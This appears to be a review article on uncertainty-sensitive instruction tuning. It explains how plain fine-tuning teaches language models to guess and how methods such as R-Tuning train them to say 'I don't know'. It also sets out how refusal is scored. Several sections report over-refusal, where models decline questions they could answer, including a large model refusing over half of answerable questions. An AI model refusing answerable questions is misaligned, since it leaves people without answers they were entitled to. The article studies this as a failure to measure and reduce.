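# Uncertainty-sensitive instruction tuning: teaching language models to recognise what they do not know

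## Known questions, unknown questions and how refusal is scored

Uncertainty-sensitive instruction tuning trains language models to decline questions whose answers they don't know. Language models write fluent text whether or not they have the facts, and researchers call the resulting false statements hallucinations. Some remedies add facts, either through further training or by supplying documents with the question. Uncertainty-sensitive tuning instead changes the model's behaviour by training it on cases where the right response is some form of "I don't know", in the hope that it learns when to give that response.

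The founding experiments, from 2023 and 2024, mostly used small open models. Nearly all compare the new training with plain instruction tuning, in which every question comes with an answer.

### What plain instruction tuning does

A language model goes through two main stages of training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Almost all its facts enter its weights, the numbers that make up the network, at this stage. A pre-trained model continues text rather than answering requests, so instruction tuning then trains it to reproduce reference answers to a much smaller set of requests. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) used only 3,468 pairs of requests and answers.

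The quantity that training drives down is the cross-entropy loss. For a question $q$ with a reference answer of $T$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model gave to the next token in the reference. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the loss is large when the model gives the reference tokens low probabilities. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) follow the common practice of computing the loss only over the answer tokens.

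Suppose the training set asks for the birthplace of a minor footballer, a fact the model did not learn in pre-training. The loss falls only if the model raises the probability of the town given as the reference answer. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, this lowers the probability of other openings, including "I don't know", and no example in the data has the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained only on correct answers therefore learns to guess. Becker and colleagues give much the same account, in which training rewards an answer that looks valid regardless of what information the model had to support it.

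Becker and colleagues gave Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, plain instruction tuning and then asked it for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. It declined four times. In the other 496 replies, an automatic check found support in Wikipedia for only 36% of the claims. Training on a much larger dataset, Tülu 3, did not help, as the model declined only once.

*R-Tuning* calls this baseline "Vanilla", *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) calls it "Van-Tuning", and *Stick to What You Know* calls it "standard SFT" (supervised fine-tuning).

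### Three kinds of gap

A model may lack an answer because the fact is missing from its weights. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, give the example "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" It is easy to look up that he was a German film and theatre director, but a model may have met his name too rarely to retain the fact. Whether such a question is unknown depends on the model, and a larger one may well have the answer. Nobody can read a list of facts off the weights, so Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, count a question as known if the model can produce the correct answer. This test is workable but rough, since a model can guess right, or hold a fact but fail to produce it because of how the question is worded.

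A contextual question is unknown when the supplied text does not contain the answer. *Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) builds such questions from a dataset of ambiguous questions, each split into narrower ones with their own passages. For example, one passage covers the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887, and another covers Einstein's 1905 theory. Swapping the passages pairs the question about 1905 with a text that is on topic but lacks the answer. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to reply "Not Provided" if the passage falls short. The question therefore counts as unknown even if the model learned the answer in training, and answering from memory is scored as a mistake.

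Other questions have no answer that anyone could know. Wen and colleagues give the example "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?", which comes from the SelfAware test set. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), SelfAware's makers collected 2,858 candidates from online question sites, kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable, and added 2,337 similar questions that do have answers. Other test sets contain questions about invented concepts or questions with a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also includes questions that are too vague to settle and questions that call for an opinion. Safety refusals are a separate matter, though surveys often discuss them alongside refusals of unanswerable questions.

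The distinction matters because a model can do well on one kind of gap and badly on another. The plain-tuned Qwen model that declined 4 of 500 biographies refused 44% of the unanswerable prompts in a test built on invented concepts. Training on answers therefore does not remove refusal altogether, which limits the argument about the loss. A plausible reason for the difference is that a made-up word is visible in the question, while nothing in a request for a biography shows that the model learned little about that person. Whatever the reason, a high refusal rate on invented concepts is weak evidence that a model will also decline when it has forgotten something.

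### Four outcomes, and the scores built on them

Once a study has sorted its questions into known and unknown, each reply falls into one of four cells.

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Known question | Wanted, if the answer is right | Over-refusal |
| Unknown question | A guess, usually a hallucination | Wanted |

Yang and colleagues identify refusals by searching the reply for phrases such as "I'm not familiar with". If a reply has no such phrase, they count it as correct when it contains the reference answer and wrong when it does not. Replies that express a refusal but also give an answer are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention and give the pattern "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be…". In their overall accuracy figure, Yang and colleagues count such a reply as correct if its answer is right.

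To see how the scores behave, suppose a model is asked 100 questions and knows the answers to 40. After plain tuning, it answers all 100, getting the 40 known questions right and the 60 unknown ones wrong. After refusal training, it answers 28 known questions correctly and 7 unknown ones incorrectly, and refuses the other 12 known and 53 unknown questions. The last column shows a model that refuses everything.

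| Score | Definition | Plain tuning | Refusal training | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known questions | Right answers ÷ known questions | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Accuracy on unknown questions | Refusals of unknown questions ÷ unknown questions | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of the two accuracies above | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Answer rate | Questions answered ÷ all questions | 100% | 35% | 0% |
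| Accuracy on answered questions | Right answers ÷ questions answered | 40% | 80% | undefined |
| Over-refusal | Refusals of known questions ÷ known questions | 0% | 30% | 100% |

Wen and colleagues call the answer rate "coverage", accuracy on answered questions "reliable accuracy" and over-refusal "over-conservativeness".

Refusal training has doubled the accuracy on answered questions here, from 40% to 80%. It has cut wrong answers from 60 to 7, but it has also cut right answers from 40 to 28. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $w$, the plain-tuned model scores $40 - 60w$ and the refusing model $28 - 7w$, so the refusing model scores higher when $w$ exceeds 12/53, or about 0.23. The penalty is surely above that in medicine, but the plain-tuned model is better for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess loses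 nothing.

The example also shows that a refusal rate on its own doesn't measure how well a model chooses which questions to refuse. A model that refused 65 of the 100 questions at random would have an answer rate of 35%, the same as after refusal training. But it would answer about 14 known and 21 unknown questions, so its accuracy on answered questions would stay at 40%, the same as after plain tuning, and it would refuse 65% of the questions it knows. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for prompts in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*. Telling a model to be careful raises its refusal rate without making it any better at choosing which questions to refuse.

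### How single scores mislead

A trivial policy can achieve a perfect value on any score in the table except F1. A model that refuses every question gets perfect accuracy on unknown questions. On SelfAware, *Abstain-R1* reports only the refusal rate on unanswerable questions, which is hard to interpret without a measure of over-refusal. A model can also reach 100% accuracy on answered questions by answering a single question it is sure of and declining the other 99.

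Real models come closer to this than one might expect. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a result from HalluLens, a hallucination benchmark, in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, had the lowest hallucination rate on one factual task when only attempted answers were counted, but also refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

A score that counts every right decision together depends on the mix of known and unknown questions. In the 100-question example, 60 questions are unknown, so refusing everything is the right decision 60 times and answering everything only 40 times. In the *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) benchmark, by contrast, 608 of the 736 questions are answerable, so a model that never refuses makes the right decision 82.6% of the time.

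The harmonic mean that Li and colleagues report as F1 handles both extremes better:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Acc}_{\text{known}} \cdot \text{Acc}_{\text{unknown}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{known}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{unknown}}}$$

F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on known and unknown questions, so it stays low if either accuracy is low. In the paper's tests, the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a Google model, scored 81.6% on known questions and 2.8% on unknown ones before any special training. An ordinary average would give it 42.2%, but its F1 was 5.4%. However, a model that refuses half of all questions at random, and answers correctly whenever it answers a known one, scores 50% on each kind and has an F1 of 50%. The same model would have an F1 of 0% if it never refused. Part of a jump in F1 can therefore come from refusing more often, without distinguishing known from unknown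 questions more accurately.

Yang and colleagues' honesty score is the ordinary average of a prudence score (roughly, the share of unknown questions refused) and one minus over-refusal. Policies that ignore the question all get 50%, whether they answer everything, refuse everything or toss a coin, while the refusing model in the example gets 79%. The drawback is that a score of 50% could describe very different models, and readers need the two components to tell them apart.

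"F1" also has several very different meanings in this literature. In SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, it combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the accuracy on answered questions. Pan and colleagues write this as $2c/(2-r)$, where $c$ is the correct-answer rate and $r$ is the refusal rate. By this formula, the refusing model in the example scores 41% and the plain-tuned model 40%. Pan and colleagues found that this score moved by as much as 70% when they changed only the prompt that sets how readily a model refuses.

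Another F1 score treats refusal as the thing to detect. Its precision is the share of refusals that fall on unknown questions, and its recall is the share of unknown questions refused. The refusing model scores 85%, only 10 points above the 75% that a model would get by refusing every question.

Becker and colleagues use this version on UnknownBench, a collection of three tests that they balanced so that half the questions in each are unanswerable. Their strongest method, which removes claims the model could not recall from the training answers, gets an F1 between 68.7% and 69.9% on the three tests. Plain tuning gets between 56.4% and 67.4%, and refusing every prompt would get 66.7%. The method's advantage over refusing every prompt is clear from its plain accuracy but not from F1 alone. Its accuracy on the same tests is between 65.9% and 70.8%, while refusing every prompt would get 50%.

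Wen and colleagues conclude that "no single metric captures all aspects of performance" and recommend reporting accuracy, refusal and answer rate together. Readers need at least separate results for known and unknown questions, and the number of each. Some studies also use average precision, for models that attach a confidence to each answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* uses the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which weighs right answers against wrong ones. Pan and colleagues use the Refusal Index, a rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong.

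## What plain instruction tuning teaches a model about facts it does not know

The idea that training on correct answers can teach a model to guess is older than the experiments that test it. Gao set it out in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate an expert's recorded actions, and plain instruction tuning is a case of it, with written answers as the actions. The trouble comes from a difference in information. An expert with plenty of common sense rarely needs to ask a question before acting. A model that imitates the expert asks just as rarely, although it has more gaps to fill. In symbols, let $x$ be the expert's action and $h$ the information that the expert had and the model lacks. The model can only learn an average over what $h$ might have been:

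$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling an action from this distribution gives the same result as guessing a value of $h$ and then acting as if it had been observed. The model therefore answers as confidently as the expert without having the expert's information, and nothing in its output shows that it is guessing.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the argument to a wider audience in an April 2023 public lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, which Berkeley News released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder's account of his talk on truthfulness describes the model's facts as a graph, from which tuning teaches it to read off answers. If a tuning question asks for the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains that fact, the model learns to report what it has. If a question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo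 and the graph has no such film, the model learns to produce a title anyway. Schulman predicted that small models would hallucinate more after training on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT has facts that they lack.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and distinguished two outcomes in the harmful case, where the model does not know the answer it is trained to give. The model may only memorise that question and answer, which does little harm. But tuning is meant to make the model generalise, and generalising from such an example teaches it to make things up. Goldberg concluded that supervised training could not solve the problem, because the trainers don't know what the model knows.

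Some readers of Goldberg's post were unconvinced. One cited a figure in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper showing that models hallucinated less after supervised tuning. Others argued that if training updates all the weights, the model can learn the new fact, as it would in pre-training, so tuning wouldn't teach it to guess. Settling this requires comparing models tuned on datasets that differ only in how many unknown facts they contain. Comparing tuned and untuned models isn't enough, because tuning changes many things at once.

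### New facts and the loss of old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not been instruction-tuned. They took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata facts such as where a place is or who founded a company.

The researchers first tested which facts the model already knew. They asked it each question using ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always picking the likeliest next token and 16 answers generated with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

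| Category | Result of the attempts | Example, with the correct answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Likeliest answer correct with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Likeliest answer correct with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Likeliest answer never correct, but at least one random draw correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
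| Unknown | No correct answer in 170 attempts | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The last category seems accurately named, since the model never got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, whatever data it was tuned on.

Each training set had 6,142 questions, and the share that were Unknown ranged from 0% to 100%. The model trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point it reproduced every training answer. Gekhman and colleagues also recorded its accuracy with early stopping, at the epoch where it did best on a separate set of development questions, which came after 5 to 10 epochs. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model could answer them only with facts from pre-training. A lower test score therefore means the model has become worse at using facts it already had.

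The model learned new facts slowly. At the early-stopping point it reproduced most of the Known training answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples from the data barely changed accuracy at that point, but keeping them lowered accuracy later in training, as the model memorised them.

| Training set | Test accuracy with early stopping | Test accuracy after 50 epochs |
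|---|---|---|
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Natural mix of all four categories | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| Half known, half Unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |

When the model was trained only on Unknown examples, even its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, which cover the facts it knew best, fell from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

To measure the relation, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the results after every epoch:

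$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown training examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The fit explains 86% of the variance. For the training set that is half known and half Unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%, once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the Unknown ones. Learning the Unknown examples as well lowers the prediction by 4.15 points. Measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points between early stopping and the end of training, although both measured values were about 2.4 points above the formula's predictions.

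The damage also extended to types of question absent from the training data. On seven held-out relations, the coefficients were smaller (3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs. Teaching a model where an obscure village is can thus make it worse at naming the founder of a company. Gekhman and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of giving answers that its knowledge does not support.

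That reading fits Schulman's argument, and the experiment answers the objection about updating all the weights, since Gekhman and colleagues updated them all and the errors still rose. But Schulman's claim concerns questions that the model cannot answer, whereas these errors are on questions that it could answer before tuning. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten those facts or still had them and failed to produce them.

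### Newer models point to forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three open models, Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen 2.5, with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions. All three showed the same pattern. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 93% accuracy on HighlyKnown facts outside the training set within two epochs, then dropped about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When trained without the Unknown questions, it finished at 95.8%.

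They then tested whether this happens because the model picks up a habit of answering regardless of what it knows. If so, any large batch of unknown facts should do similar harm, whatever the names look like. They invented some facts about realistic names, such as that a city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, and others of the same kind about codes like "Loc_fcfb42". With the realistic names, the model lost more old facts as the number of new ones grew, and began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. With the codes, it lost almost nothing, even after a million new facts.

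This fits poorly with both the habit explanation and the idea that the model runs out of capacity. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. Similar names have overlapping representations in the network, so an update that stores something about Bergadena also disturbs what it has stored about Milan.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also found that training a model on new facts worsens its recall of facts it already knows. They invented people with four attributes (birth year, death year, university and major) and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of them through extra pre-training. They then tuned the model on questions about all four attributes, using unknown people for one attribute and known people for the other three. When the model was asked about people it knew, its accuracy on the attribute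 tuned with unknown people fell by more than half. Their default schedule was only three epochs, so a short training run does not always protect known facts the way it did for PaLM 2-S.

Their results also complicate the linear relationship in Gekhman and colleagues' regression. A small number of unknown examples reduced accuracy sharply when they were the only examples of their attribute. When known examples of the same attribute stayed in the data, accuracy fell gradually until the unknown ones outnumbered them. A dataset with few new facts overall could therefore still be harmful if everything it contains on one topic is new to the model.

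Accuracy falls less in more ordinary training. Kaplan and colleagues tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. The model's accuracy on held-out facts ended 2.6 points below where it started and 7.4 points below the best that any of their runs reached.

The finding that new facts cause errors has held up on newer models, but it now looks mostly like evidence of forgetting. A separate experiment addresses whether tuning also shapes how a model responds to questions it never had the answer to.

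### Wrong answers follow the training targets

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, started from what training can achieve on a question whose answer the model lacks. The model has no useful link between question and answer to strengthen. It can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like, and giving the same prediction for all of them. Kang and colleagues call this the "blind guess" and define it as the distribution over answers that minimises the total loss on the unfamiliar training examples. For $m$ such examples with targets $t_1, \dots, t_m$ and the cross-entropy loss, the guess $G$ is

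$$G=\arg\min_{P}\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P(t_j)\right)$$

The formula does not include the questions because the guess does not depend on them. The best guess gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the targets. If half the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have the target B and half have C, predicting B and C with probability 0.5 each gives a loss of 0.69 per question, compared with 1.39 for spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D.

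Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a tuned model falls back on this same guess for new unfamiliar questions. They tuned Llama 2 7B, an open Meta model, on two training sets that differed only in the targets of the unfamiliar examples. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and counted as unfamiliar if the untuned model gave the correct letter a probability below roughly 70%. In the first set, the targets were evenly spread over the four letters. In the second, the familiar questions kept that even spread, but the unfamiliar ones had only B and C as targets. Both tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards an even spread over all four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C.

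They ran the corresponding test for refusal on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. A question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of twelve sampled answers were wrong. A model tuned on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model tuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly gave that reply instead, while still answering most familiar questions correctly.

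A third training set, used as a control, contained just as many "I don't know" targets but did not reserve them for unfamiliar questions. The resulting model refused at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar. So a model learns when to refuse only if the refusals in its training data are attached to questions that that particular model can't answer.

Since the models differed only in the targets of their training examples, those targets must have caused the different replies, and the effect carried over to questions outside the training set. Refusal can therefore be taught through the choice of targets, but the trainer has to find out what the model doesn't know before writing them. Repeated sampling gives a usable estimate of this, and R-Tuning's relabelling works from a simpler one, although Goldberg thought finding it out was the obstacle.

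Kang and colleagues found the same fallback when they trained with rewards instead of target answers. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random choice among four letters lost 1.75 points on average. When refusing also lost 3 points, guessing was the better policy, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When refusing lost no points, it increasingly refused to answer them.

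Reward models, which score another model's answers during training, behaved similarly. If all their unfamiliar training examples had high scores, they gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether or not these were true. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on answers sampled from the same base model, so that its unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores. Llama 2 trained with that reward model wrote biographies in which 64% of the facts were true, compared with 47% after plain instruction tuning and 53% with a standard reward model. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 80%, 45% and 54% respectively. Many of the improved responses had less detail about obscure subjects.

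In their own smaller refusal trial, Gekhman and colleagues took the training set that was half Known and half Unknown and replaced the Unknown answers with "I don't know".

| Training targets | Stopping point | Answer rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | Early | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0 | 57.0 |
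| "I don't know" for Unknown | Early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3 | 22.4 |
| Correct answers throughout | 50 epochs | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8 | 61.2 |
| "I don't know" for Unknown | 50 epochs | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4 | 21.2 |

The last two columns follow from the answer rate and the accuracy. With early stopping, relabelling lost about 7 right answers per 100 questions and prevented about 35 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one. Refusing at random would have left the accuracy on answered questions at 43%, so the model had some success in choosing which questions to refuse. Its accuracy also stayed at 61.8% through the long training that hurt the plain-tuned model. Kaplan and colleagues' account offers a simple explanation, since an example that ends in "I don't know" contains no new fact to interfere with old ones.

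Neither experiment shows how well refusal works outside the setting tested. Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same datasets as their training questions, and their theory covers wholly unfamiliar questions better than questions about which a model has partial knowledge. Both studies also fixed their labels before training, although what a model can answer may change during training.

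### Guesses that begin before tuning

Unknown facts in the tuning data can't be the only source of hallucination, because Gekhman and colleagues' model gave false answers before it was tuned, when they were sorting their questions. When asked where Benedict is, it replied with places such as Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. The prompts encouraged guessing, since they contained four questions with answers and no refusals.

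There is also a theoretical argument that some hallucination comes from pre-training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites Kalai and Vempala (2024), who derived a minimum hallucination rate on certain classes of facts for calibrated models, meaning models whose probabilities match how often they are right. Better calibration therefore does not remove the errors on those facts. Benchmarks that give no credit for refusing may also encourage guessing.

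The InstructGPT figure is therefore compatible with Schulman's argument. A tuned model can hallucinate less than the base model but more than it would if the tuning data contained no facts unknown to it. The case for teaching refusal doesn't depend on where the guessing started, because Kang and colleagues changed the replies to unfamiliar questions by altering only the tuning targets.

### Keeping training answers within the model's knowledge

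If unknown facts in the training answers do harm, a trainer can leave them out instead of relabelling them. For Gekhman and colleagues' model, dropping the Unknown examples barely affected accuracy with early stopping and avoided the damage that came with longer training. But filtering can be too strict. A model tuned only on HighlyKnown facts got 60.1% of the MaybeKnown test questions right, while one tuned on MaybeKnown facts got 69.9% and did about as well on the HighlyKnown questions. Training on facts the model only sometimes gets right seems to help it produce such facts more reliably.

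Longer answers usually mix known and unknown facts, so dropping them whole would waste a lot of data. One alternative is to have the model write its own training answers. *FLAME*, a 2024 paper by Lin, Gao and colleagues, compared tuning on text from the pre-trained model with tuning on text from a version that could consult retrieved documents. Gekhman and colleagues report that tuning on the retrieval-assisted text made the model less factual. The likely reason is that this text contained facts the model did not have, even though one would expect it to be more accurate. Gekhman and colleagues add that Meta also matched the instruction-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what those models had learned in pre-training.

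*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) adapts the training answers to what the model can reliably produce. The scores below are for Llama 3 70B, and only content the model was capable of giving counts as desired. The comparison includes tuning on randomly trimmed answers, to check whether shorter answers alone would explain the gain.

| Training answers | Wikipedia | Mathematics | Medical questions | Coding |
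|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Trimmed at random | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| "I don't know" targets | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| *HALT* | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

The gain is large on Wikipedia and negligible on medical questions. It also depends on what counts as desired content. If everything in a full answer counts, *HALT* scores 0.33 on Wikipedia against 0.26 for unchanged answers, about the same in mathematics, and slightly lower in coding, at 0.41 against 0.44. "I don't know" targets may score low because they withhold the whole answer when only part of it is beyond the model, but their scores also varied widely between runs.

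Filtering doesn't help when the aim is to add new facts. Kaplan and colleagues instead penalised the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. The small Qwen model then learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary tuning, and its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between words, protected old facts to a similar degree, but the model learned hardly any new ones. On Alpaca, both methods left the model's recall more accurate than before tuning.

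However, protecting old facts does not teach a model to decline questions it cannot answer. Gekhman and colleagues' most accurate model, tuned only on MaybeKnown facts, got just 1.0% of the Unknown test questions right, and it had seen no examples of refusals. Filtering out the unknown questions also removes the examples a trainer would need to teach the model to refuse.

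## R-Tuning: labelling training questions by what the model gets wrong

R-Tuning, short for refusal-aware instruction tuning, keeps the questions that filtering would remove and marks them as ones the model is unsure of. Zhang and colleagues released the method in 2023 and presented it in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. R-Tuning is still a standard baseline, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) re-implements it largely as published.

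### Marking the questions

The untuned model first answers every training question once. Zhang and colleagues compare its answers with the reference answers and sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong. For short answers, they accept a reply if the reference appears in its first few tokens. For multiple-choice questions, they treat the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

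They then write the training targets. In the main version, which they call padding, every question keeps its reference answer. They follow the answer with a fixed question asking whether the model is sure that it answered accurately from its internal knowledge, and then add "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Another version, R-Tuning-R, replaces the reference answer with an expression of ignorance when the model got the question wrong. The table shows the targets for two questions, assuming the untuned model gets Parvanov right and Willenborg wrong.

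| | Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of? | Where was Blaine Willenborg born? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | Bulgaria | Miami |
| R-Tuning (padding) | Bulgaria, then "I am sure" | Miami, then "I am unsure" |
| R-Tuning-R (replacement) | Bulgaria | "It is not known" |

Training then runs as in plain instruction tuning, with the loss computed over the answer and the marker. At test time, the padding model gives its answer, a script adds the fixed question and the words "I am", and the model completes the sentence. The model therefore always gives an answer, and it refuses only in the sense that someone can discard the answers it marks "unsure".

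Padding still trains the model on "Miami", a fact it apparently does not know. Gekhman and colleagues found that memorising such facts does harm, but the harm may have been small here because Zhang and colleagues trained for only one epoch.

Padding also limits what the model can learn from the marker. In training, "I am unsure" always follows a correct answer, because the reference answer replaces the model's mistake. The model can learn which questions tend to carry the marker, but it gets no practice at noticing that an answer is wrong.

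Replacement avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues still preferred padding, because replacement discards usable reference answers and gives no confidence for ranking the replies. They took 16 of their refusal phrases from the SelfAware paper, and several, such as "There is much debate", fit only unanswerable questions. When they asked a model tuned this way where Hippolyte Le Bas died, it was right to decline, but it said the answer was impossible to know, which is false because he is known to have died in Paris.

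Later work uses the name R-Tuning for both versions. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, and Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, both train models to answer "I don't know" to the training questions they got wrong. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) does the same for models that consult retrieved text.

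One attempt per question is a crude test of knowledge, especially when there are four options. Before tuning, OpenLLaMA 3B, the smallest model in the study, got 21% of the MMLU test questions right, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Most of its "I am sure" labels on MMLU must therefore have gone to lucky guesses. Other methods sample many answers to each question and set a threshold on the share that is correct.

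### Sorting by disagreement

R-Tuning-U sorts the questions without checking any answers. The untuned model answers each question ten times, with some randomness, and Zhang and colleagues compute the entropy of the answers:

$$u=-\sum_{j} p(a_j\mid q)\,\ln p(a_j\mid q)$$

Here $p(a_j\mid q)$ is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer $a_j$ to question $q$. Suppose seven attempts give one town, two give another and one gives a third. Then

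$$u=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.25+0.32+0.23\approx 0.80$$

Ten answers split nine to one have an entropy of about 0.33, and ten identical answers have an entropy of zero. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the label "I am unsure", and the rest get "I am sure". Sorting the questions this way doesn't require reference answers, though the training targets still contain them.

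Entropy measures disagreement among the model's answers, so a question is labelled "sure" if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. The method also labels half the questions "unsure" regardless of how much the model knows. Before tuning, LLaMA 7B (one of Meta's first open models) got 38% of the questions right on one of the test sets. If the training questions were about as hard, it would have missed about 62 in every 100, and marking 50 as unsure would have left at least 12 missed questions marked as sure.

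Another weakness is that the formula treats rewordings of the same answer as different answers. If five replies read "The capital of France is Paris" and five read "Paris is France's capital", the entropy is 0.69, almost as high as for the three towns. Tjandra and colleagues, who point this out, group replies by meaning first, which brings the entropy to zero.

Zhang and colleagues also used entropy to check the original split by correctness. They gave each training question to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, five times. On short factual questions, the average entropy of GPT-3.5's answers was 0.475 for those LLaMA 7B had answered correctly and 0.694 for those it had missed. They took this as a sign that the missed questions were harder, which supported the split. But it also means that the labels partly reflect how hard a question is for language models in general, whereas Kang and colleagues'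 control suggests that refusals should follow the particular model's gaps. On one claim-verification dataset, the pattern was reversed for OpenLLaMA 3B, with GPT-3.5's entropy averaging 0.413 on the questions OpenLLaMA got right and 0.219 on those it missed.

### Average precision

The padding model answers everything and attaches a confidence, so Zhang and colleagues score it by how well the confidence ranks its answers. They sort the answers from most to least confident and go down the list. At each position $k$, precision $P(k)$ is the share of answers so far that are right, and recall $R(k)$ is the share of all the model's right answers found so far. Average precision is

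$$\text{AP}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(R(k)-R(k-1)\big)\,P(k)$$

Recall rises only at a right answer, so AP is the mean of the precisions at the right answers. If five answers come out right, right, wrong, right, wrong, the precisions at the three right answers are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the AP is 0.92. If both wrong answers came first, the precisions would be 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and the AP would be 0.48.

In a long list, a random order gives an AP close to the model's accuracy, so a model can raise its AP by answering more questions correctly as well as by better estimating which of its answers are correct. AP also doesn't use a threshold, so it doesn't measure how many questions a model would refuse in use.

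The single-task experiments used MMLU and ParaRel, a set of short factual questions in 31 domains. Zhang and colleagues trained on questions from some domains, then tested on other questions from the same domains and on questions from new domains. For ParaRel, they used 5,575 training questions, 5,584 test questions from the same domains and 13,974 from new domains.

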